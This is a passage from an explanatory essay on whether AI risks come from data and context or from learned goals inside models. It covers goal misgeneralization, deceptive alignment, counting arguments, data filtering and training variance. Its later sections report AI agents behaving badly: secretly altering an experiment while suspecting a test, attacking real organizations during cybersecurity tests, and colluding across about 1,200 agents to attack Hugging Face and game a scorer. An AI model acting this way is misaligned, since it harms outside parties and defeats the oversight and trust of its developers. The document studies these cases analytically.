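Next they varied the training levels. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, and more variation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to pursue coins anywhere in a level even if its training coins were all in the rightmost 20 percent. The coins' positions only had to vary enough for the agent to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

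Adding a little variety to the training data was not always enough. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

*CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent keeps learning in the changed levels without reward information there. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. So developers may be able to correct an agent's goal after the original training if they can first let it learn from the new situations.

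### What a description of the levels could have shown

One line in a datasheet for the CoinRun levels, recording that the coin was always at the right-hand end next to a wall, could have exposed the flaw. Someone who knew to ask whether anything else always accompanied the reward would have spotted the problem before training began. The remedy was also a change to the data. Both points favor the data-and-context account.

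But the reader would have needed to know what to look for. CoinRun comes from a set of games whose designers varied the levels so that agents would learn skills that carry over to new levels. A summary such as "100,000 levels with varied layouts and obstacles" would have been accurate and reassuring. In a real dataset, many features may always accompany success, and most of them are harmless.

Even someone who noticed the coin's fixed position could not have been sure what the agent would learn from it. The agent might have learned to go to the coin, to go right, or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of one agent had learned different things from the same levels. The agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible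 difference to them. The researchers then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had also learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

A simpler experiment shows the same limit. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, it pursued the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data fit "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well. A complete description of the mazes would have revealed this ambiguity, but not that the agent would usually choose by color.

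### Harm from a capable model with the wrong goal

An agent that runs past a coin does no harm, so premise 4 needs other support. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system can cause only accidents, while a competent one with a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. How bad the outcomes can get depends on what the system can reach, so a wrong goal matters little in a game but much more in a system that controls money or infrastructure.

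Hubinger and colleagues are most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model would behave well in training to protect a different goal that it intends to pursue later. They give three conditions for this. The model's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The model must understand to some degree that training is selecting it for a particular objective. And it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does. Such a model would pass any test it recognized as a test. Adding varied examples might not help, because the model would give the right answers to those too.

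They also give reasons to doubt that training would produce such a model. Watching for a chance to defect takes computation that a sincerely aligned model could use for the task, so training that rewards speed would discourage deception. But they add that the extra computation could be small on complex tasks.

The CoinRun agents could not do this, and Langosco and colleagues write that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Their experiments support premise 3 well but barely support premise 4. Later work on language models comes closer to showing harmful conduct. In research on emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow, flawed task leads to harmful behavior well beyond that task.

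### The dispute over counting arguments

The four premises show only that training could produce a dangerous goal. Some researchers try to establish how likely this is by counting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favors Ys, it will probably produce an X.

Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to deceptive models in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a means to some goal beyond training. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to do this, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers than honest models. In what Carlsmith calls the strict version of the argument, this means we should expect training to select a schemer. He prefers a "hazy"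 version, which supports only giving scheming substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for it to arise, though he admits that this version is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Networks trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs, learn to add pairs they have not seen. A counting argument would predict that they memorize the examples and fail on everything else, because an enormous number of functions give the right answers on those 992 pairs and almost all of them give wrong answers on most others.

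Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on training examples and badly on others. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on the others. Ordinary training on the same problem found a network that was 98.5 percent accurate on new examples, even though many bad networks lay close by, so it was plainly not selecting networks at random.

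Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. The principle works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice so that each face is equally likely. If it were applied to every angle at which a die might come to rest, it would predict that dice often balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

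Defenders of counting reply that the parody counts the wrong things. One of them, commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says the parody seriously misuses the mathematics. A sounder count would look at the programs a network could implement and give simpler ones more weight, as in the probability calculation for competing rules. On that count, networks should learn to add, as they do. The same defender concedes having no "airtight" mathematical argument that deception is likely.

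Both sides of the discussion that Belrose and Pope started can cite CoinRun. A critic of counting arguments points to the levels with randomly placed coins. Countless strange rules would have fit the training set that included them, but agents learned the intended rule once a few percent of levels ruled out "go right." With the original training set, though, the same preference for simple rules had given agents the wrong goal. That preference helps only if the simplest rule that fits the data is the one the developer wants. Another participant adds that a capable schemer would answer correctly whatever its goal, so no training example could rule its goal out. The CoinRun agents were far too limited to do this, so they are weak evidence about scheming in either direction.

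Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a "true" goal underneath its behavior. They imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for many surgical plans and selects the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The hospital program therefore has an explicit inner objective. Belrose and Pope expect that, given vastly more plans, it would find ones that fool the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they do not expect it to blackmail the administrators. This is a good reply to anyone who infers scheming from the mere presence of an inner objective. It is less reassuring about harm in general, since never operating would also harm patients.

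The parody refutes the strict argument, because counting every function equally gives false predictions about real networks. But it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 percent. Training favors rules that carry over to new examples, but that is little evidence about schemers until someone shows that scheming is not such a rule. A schemer could pursue the same goal in training and in use, and behave differently only because its opportunities had changed.

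### Abilities that appear with scale

Training can also give a model abilities its developers did not expect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, neither a description of the training data nor a test of a smaller model would give much warning.

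Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) object in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
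|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The ability in the left column improves steadily, but anyone who saw only the right column might think it had appeared suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the improvement looked much more gradual. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

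This shows that researchers can predict some jumps if they measure the right thing beforehand. The jumps still matter, because many real tasks give no partial credit either. A ten-step attack on a computer network fails if one step fails, so a small improvement at each step could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. Some jumps also remain under metrics that give partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, even with such metrics, models performed at chance on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain threshold.

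### Removing an ability by removing data

If abilities come from data, developers should be able to prevent a dangerous one by leaving out the text that teaches it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using automated filters to remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such weapons, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

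The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Those methods suppress knowledge that a model already has, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

Rathi and Radford (2026) refined the method in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, the effect was equivalent to making medical learning about 7,000 times less compute-efficient.

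These results are among the best evidence for the data-and-context account, because they come from experiments in which changing the data changed the model predictably. Context still matters, because the filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the prompt, as a search tool might. A company could therefore undo much of the protection by connecting such a model to the web.

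Filtering training data also removes some abilities more easily than others. Knowledge of how to grow a particular pathogen appears in a limited number of specialized documents, and removing them would hardly affect most users. But the ability to break into computers draws on programming, networking and debugging, which developers want a coding assistant to be good at. Developers could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that could work out much of what the manuals contained.

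## Do the two accounts contradict each other?

The CoinRun and *Deep Ignorance* experiments each gave some support to both accounts. Whether the accounts contradict each other depends on what people mean by saying a risk "originates" in the data, the model or the setting.

### Four meanings of "originates"

Take the hiring assistant that ranks women lower. Someone who says that the problem originates in the company's hiring records could mean any of four things:

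| Meaning | Claim about the hiring records | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | With different records, the gap would have been smaller or absent | Retrain the model on altered records |
| Location | The records hold the tendency | Delete the records after training and see whether the gap remains |
| Responsibility | The people who made or chose the records should answer for the harm | Find out what they knew and what they could have done |
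| Remedy | Changing the records is the best way to prevent the harm | Compare the cost and effect of other remedies |

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. The old records may have caused the gap, but deleting them after training would not close it, because the tendency is now in the model's weights. The company may be responsible for using the model without testing it, even if it had no reason to doubt the records. Hiding applicants' names might be the quickest remedy, though the model could still pick up other signs of their sex.

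Much of the apparent disagreement between the two accounts comes from their proponents answering different questions. Proponents of the data-and-context account mostly make claims about cause, responsibility and remedy. When Gebru and colleagues write that datasets influence a model's behavior, they don't deny that the model produces that behavior. Proponents of the learned-computation account mostly discuss where the problem is located. Hubinger and colleagues place a learned goal inside the model, but they accept that training put it there.

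The two accounts partly contradict each other. They imply different choices for a regulator who can fund only one team of inspectors, either people who examine datasets and uses or people who test models and study their activations. They also differ about cause, specifically how far a model's tendencies could change if a developer kept the data and altered only the training.

### Where a bias is and who is to blame for it

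The philosopher Catherine Stinson found a similar confusion in arguments about algorithmic bias, including the one between LeCun and Gebru over PULSE. Stinson (2022) points out in *Fuck the Algorithm* that people who sort bias into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms are mixing up where a bias occurs with who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

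One of Stinson's examples involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than planned to hire enough teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The list of names was accurate, so there was no error in the data to correct. The bias came from using a harmless rule to hand out something scarce. It is harder to say whether the boards were to blame. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed, and the boards may have been neither.

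The paper takes its title from a chant by British students. When their final exams were cancelled in 2020 because of COVID-19, an algorithm adjusted the grades their teachers had given. On average, students at private schools gained and students at state schools in poor neighborhoods lost. If a school had never produced a student with the top grade, the model could not predict that grade for any student there, however good their record. Stinson attributes this bias to how the model was built, not to the data, which covered every school's past results.

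The unfairness depended on both the rule and the schools' very unequal past results. If every school had had the same history, the rule would have treated their students alike. Even with these unequal records, a rule that gave more weight to each student's own work would have done less harm.

### Why nobody can work out the shares

When two causes work together like this, it is tempting to ask how much each contributed. An invented example shows why there may be no answer. A developer has two datasets and two training methods, trains a model with each combination, and measures how often each model deletes a user's files without permission:

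| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0% | 0% |
| Dataset B | 0% | 40% |

Someone who compares the two models trained with method 2 will attribute the whole 40-point difference to the dataset, while someone who compares the two trained on dataset B will attribute it all to the method. Both comparisons are sound, but the two effects add up to 80 points when there are only 40 to explain.

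The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about heredity and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each one built. The analysis of variance is a standard statistical method that divides the variation in a population among its sources. Lewontin objected to treating the resulting percentages as shares of causation, because they depend on which genes and environments are common in that population.

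The same thing happens with the invented models. If all four combinations are equally common, data accounts for a third of the variation, training for a third, and the combination of the two for a third. If nine in ten developers adopt method 2 while the datasets remain evenly split, data's share rises to 82 percent and training's falls to 9 percent, although neither the datasets nor the methods have changed. If nine in ten adopt dataset B instead, and the methods remain evenly split, training's share is 82 percent. The shares that *EigenBench* assigned to persona and model depend in the same way on the mix of personas and models.

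Game theorists have rules for dividing credit that would give the dataset and the method 20 points each. Such a rule may be fair, but choosing it is a decision about fairness and adds no information about the models.

Assigning shares to causes does make sense when their effects add up. If dataset B added 20 points with either method, and method 2 added 10 points with either dataset, the developer could say that the data mattered twice as much. So the claim that harms come "mainly" from data and context has a clear meaning only if the effects add up, or if whoever makes the claim specifies a population of systems. The developer in the invented example can still choose a remedy without shares. Changing either the dataset or the method would prevent the deletions, so the choice depends on cost and side effects.

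### Is safety a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might warn of an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. To avoid ever writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write email at all, including ordinary marketing. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than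 ask whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means. They make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they see some use in testing models.

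Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. *Deep Ignorance* supports this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Filtering the training data removed much of the dangerous knowledge with far less loss of usefulness than refusing all such requests would cause, although it could not guarantee that the model would never help a bioterrorist.

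A deeper problem is that the phishing argument depends on missing information, so it doesn't cover a model that has the information it needs and still acts badly. The importance of context also doesn't show that the model lacks a tendency of its own. We can compare two models' tendencies by putting them in the same context, just as we would strike two glasses equally hard to find out which is more fragile.

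Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to earlier tests in which models blackmailed fictional users. They put twelve models through the same simulated scenario, 20 times each. Each model played a research assistant at an AI company that was about to run an experiment the assistant had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs while presenting it as normal. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, though many of them interfered without permission and told the team.

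The scenario was the same for every model, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. But Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models. A scenario developed on another model might have led that model to misbehave instead. In 12 of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in a test, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The experiment is good evidence that models differ in their tendencies, but it does not support the idea that a model could have one safety score for every setting, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right on that point.

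### Models that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, something had gone wrong with the test setting, and some of the models had also behaved badly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to break into a fictional target inside a simulation. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner meant that they did. They gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a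 model to its tools and instructions. The company saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

The three models behaved differently, however. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it must still be in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Its verdict fairly explains how the models came to reach real systems, but it is less convincing about Opus 4.7, because the faulty setup doesn't explain why a model would continue after recognizing that the target was real.

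The OpenAI incident was much larger. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Missing information makes the phishing example persuasive, but it does not explain this conduct.

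OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names causes in both training and the setting. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks that reinforcement may have encouraged similar conduct in the tests. The company also believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from training in which agents were meant to work together.

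OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect its public products. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The weights were the same, so this is strong evidence that context matters. But the instructions and software may only mask the tendency, and anyone who ran the model without them could encounter it again.

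The model's capability also mattered. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that the models had become more powerful. A weaker model in the same poorly protected test would probably have failed its task and done no damage outside the test. As in the invented table, harm required both a capable, persistent model and weak safeguards, so it would be pointless to ask what percentage of the incident was the model's fault.

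The explanation from training is less well supported than the rest because it comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the earlier incidents in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior in such cases.

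### Does talk of a model's goals protect companies?

A sentence such as "the agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company that built and ran the agents. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to this way of talking in their response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published their statement on March 31, 2023. The four had also written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*.

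They argued that language that exaggerates and humanizes these systems "misattributes agency" and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They wanted the law to make companies disclose training data and model designs, and to hold builders accountable for their products' outputs.

Institutions do sometimes blame their software to avoid responsibility. Stinson describes how Stanford Hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm" when the hospital's first round of COVID-19 vaccinations left out residents, doctors in training who worked directly with infected patients.

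Describing a model's tendencies does not excuse its developer. If a kennel sells a dog that it knows will bite, that knowledge makes the kennel more blameworthy. Showing that a developer was negligent likewise requires evidence that it should have known what its model tended to do. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed an agent's unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but that the people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not appreciate their significance. A critic who refused to discuss the model's tendencies would have to leave out some of the best evidence against the company.

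A company can also use the data-and-context account to deflect blame, by saying that its model merely reflects the internet or that a contractor set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic mainly blames the setup in its own case, but says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The 2023 statement also dismissed worries about "powerful digital minds" as a distraction from present harms. That dismissal is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed the company whether or not the agents have anything like a mind. If anything, the attack strengthens the demand that builders be held responsible for their products.

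### A position that combines the accounts

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) combines the two accounts. Patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a model, and those structures determine how the model behaves in new situations. Most current methods of making models behave well, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from people's preferences, work by changing what the model learns from. Developers therefore program models indirectly, through data, without knowing what structures they are creating inside them.

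To show how this could go wrong, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how systems such as neural networks generalize. Suppose that a model could settle on either of two solutions. U is a simple shortcut that fits the data slightly less well. V is the behavior the developer wants, which fits better but is more complex. After n examples, the odds of U against V are roughly:

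log(odds) ≈ Δℓ · n + Δλ · log n

Here Δℓ is V's average error minus U's, which is negative because V fits better. Δλ is V's complexity minus U's, which is positive. A positive total favors the shortcut. With invented values of −0.01 for Δℓ and 5 for Δλ, the total is about +25 after 1,000 examples and −54 after 10,000, and it changes sign at about 4,200. Even if the data perfectly single out the right behavior, a developer with too few examples could end up with the shortcut.

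The formula describes Bayesian inference, an idealized form of learning that works differently from ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small language-model-like networks nevertheless followed a similar path, first approaching a simpler solution and then settling on a more complex one. In those experiments, however, the simpler solution was a general rule and the more complex one was memorization, so a preference for simplicity favored the general rule.

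Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat data as a cause of risk and the inside of the model as its location. They recommend changing the data as a remedy once researchers understand what the changes do. Both accounts could accept most of this. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say little about responsibility, and they set aside the question of whose purposes an AI system should serve, which many proponents of the data-and-context account would want to settle first.

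Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They reply that engineers first built steam engines by tinkering, but needed a theory of heat to make them safe once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison is a good reason to look for a theory, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one in time. They concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

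Reinforcement learning makes the task harder. The agents in OpenAI's training run produced the probing that training then reinforced, so someone who read only the data assembled beforehand would not have seen it.

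## Can the same data produce different models?

Even a complete record of the training text, including every attempt the model made during reinforcement learning, might not be enough to determine how the model will behave, because training also involves chance. The software draws random numbers to set the model's starting weights and to shuffle the examples, and a number called the random seed fixes those draws. A developer can therefore retrain the model with only the seed changed and see which of its dispositions stay the same.

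### How examples leave a choice open

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, as with the café that was closed on rainy Mondays, so the learner's inductive bias has to choose. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Bayes' rule describes how the examples and the bias combine:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule), the prior, is the probability the learner gives a rule before seeing any examples, and represents the inductive bias. P(data | rule), the likelihood, is how probable the examples would be if the rule were correct. P(rule | data), the posterior, is the rule's probability after the learner has seen the examples. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each rule's product of prior and likelihood must be divided by the sum of these products for all the rules to give a probability.

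Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. It could use a "shared words" rule and answer yes if every word of the second sentence appears in the first, or it could use a "grammar" rule and work out who did what to whom. Both rules give the correct answer that "The nurse and the pilot slept" implies "The nurse slept" but not "The judge slept". But if the model is asked whether "The nurse called the pilot" implies "The pilot called the nurse", it will answer yes with the shared words rule and no with the grammar rule.

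The shared-words rule is simpler, so we assign it a prior probability of 0.8 and the grammar rule 0.2. Human labelers make mistakes, so we assume that each label matches the correct rule's answer 95 percent of the time. If the rules agree on all 1,000 training pairs, they give the labels the same probability, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of the shared-words rule. Adding more pairs on which the rules agree, even a million, would not change these odds.

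Now add a few pairs that separate the rules, with labels that fit the grammar rule. Each label has a probability of 0.95 under grammar and 0.05 under shared words, so each one multiplies the odds for grammar by 19:

| Separating pairs | Odds of grammar to shared words | Probability of grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 19 to 4 | 83% |
| 2 | 361 to 4 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 4 | 99.94% |

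Even a learner that initially preferred shared words to grammar by a million to one would favor grammar after five such pairs. In CoinRun, the few levels with randomly placed coins similarly helped the agent learn to pursue the coin rather than run to the end of the level.

Real training does not carry out this calculation, and it usually needs far more than three examples. Each run also ends with a single set of weights, so the 20 percent for grammar does not describe a mixture of rules within one model. A rough way to apply the formula is to treat the posterior as the share of training runs that would end with each rule. On that reading, the original 1,000 pairs would produce the grammar rule in about one run out of five, and checking the models on those pairs would not show which runs had learned it.

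### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a very similar experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on a large collection of sentence pairs. Every copy had the same pretrained weights. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT differed.

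On new pairs from the same collection, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two of them gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. The researchers then used pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would score 50 percent:

| Construction that a model must understand | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
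|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scores near zero does much worse than guessing, which suggests that it follows something like the shared-words rule. The highest-scoring copies seem to have learned some grammar from the same examples. But all 100 copies failed on passive verbs, so chance affected some of their dispositions much more than others.

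According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies fall into two groups, one that uses grammar and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights, as one would expect if each copy had learned one of two procedures rather than something in between.

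McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways to make the copies more alike. Developers could use models with stronger inductive biases, which changes the prior, or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, which changes the likelihood.

### The same problem outside language

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers retrained models, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, and gave them stress tests, which check for specific behavior that users need. Models with matching scores on held-out data differed on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

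D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure. Winkler and colleagues had studied a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so using it made any model more accurate on them. Retraining with another seed would probably not help, but a careful reader could have spotted the problem from a datasheet that mentioned the ink. With underspecification, a model could score just as well without the shortcut, and only some training runs produce a model that uses it. A reader could at best learn from a datasheet that both outcomes are possible.

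### What newer experiments add about data and size

Both of those studies used models that are now very old. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used small networks so they could control every training sentence. The networks learned to turn statements into questions in an artificial English of 72 words. Every training example fit both the correct rule, "move the main auxiliary verb to the front", and a wrong one, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front". Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network that follows the correct rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that follows the wrong rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

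The researchers trained the networks with 50 seeds, and all of them reached 100 percent on ordinary test questions. Whether they learned the correct rule depended on a side task in which they repeated statements. No network learned the rule without the side task, or when the repeated statements had no clause between subject and verb. When all the statements had such a clause, most networks learned it. The repeated statements never showed how to form a question. The question examples were the same each time, so a person who inspected only those examples would have missed the data that made the difference.

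Networks trained on a mixture of the two kinds of statement gave different results depending on the random seed. When 10 percent of the statements lacked the interrupting clause, the networks that settled on a rule scored close to either 100 or 0 percent on questions where the two rules give different answers. Others kept switching between rules throughout training. The data thus determined how likely each outcome was, and the result depended on the seed when no outcome was close to certain.

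Larger models may be less sensitive to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Retraining them from scratch would have cost too much, so they replaced the models' final layers with random weights 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two clusters. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, while the other did at least as well as guessing. The larger model's copies consistently scored around the level of guessing or above, and the smaller model's copies did too once questions made up more than 20 percent.

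Zhao and colleagues think chance differences between training runs explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that Wei's and Schaeffer's teams disagreed about. The chance that a run succeeds may rise gradually with model size, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size sees a sudden jump at the first size where the run succeeds.

Larger models do not always vary less between runs, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task. After allowing for luck in the choice of test questions, it estimated that accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. For the smaller model, most of the apparent difference between good and bad runs was luck. The top 15 percent of its runs on one set of questions beat the average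 by only 0.09 points on another.

### Changing the training method

Developers can also change how a model learns from a text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026) for two effects. One is emergent misalignment, in which harmful fine-tuning on a narrow task spreads to unrelated behavior. The other is subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data unrelated to that trait.

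The researchers made a teacher by fine-tuning a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The student was the same model without that fine-tuning. They compared three ways of training the student, keeping the teacher, the student's starting weights, the prompts, the batch size and the number of training steps the same. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to imitate answers the teacher had written. In off-policy distillation, it also trained on the teacher's answers, but learned to match the probability the teacher gave every possible next token. Before the student trained on these answers, another model removed any harmful ones. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token.

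They then changed the prompts from everyday requests to math problems. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, the average shares of misaligned answers afterward were:

| Training method | After everyday requests | After math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

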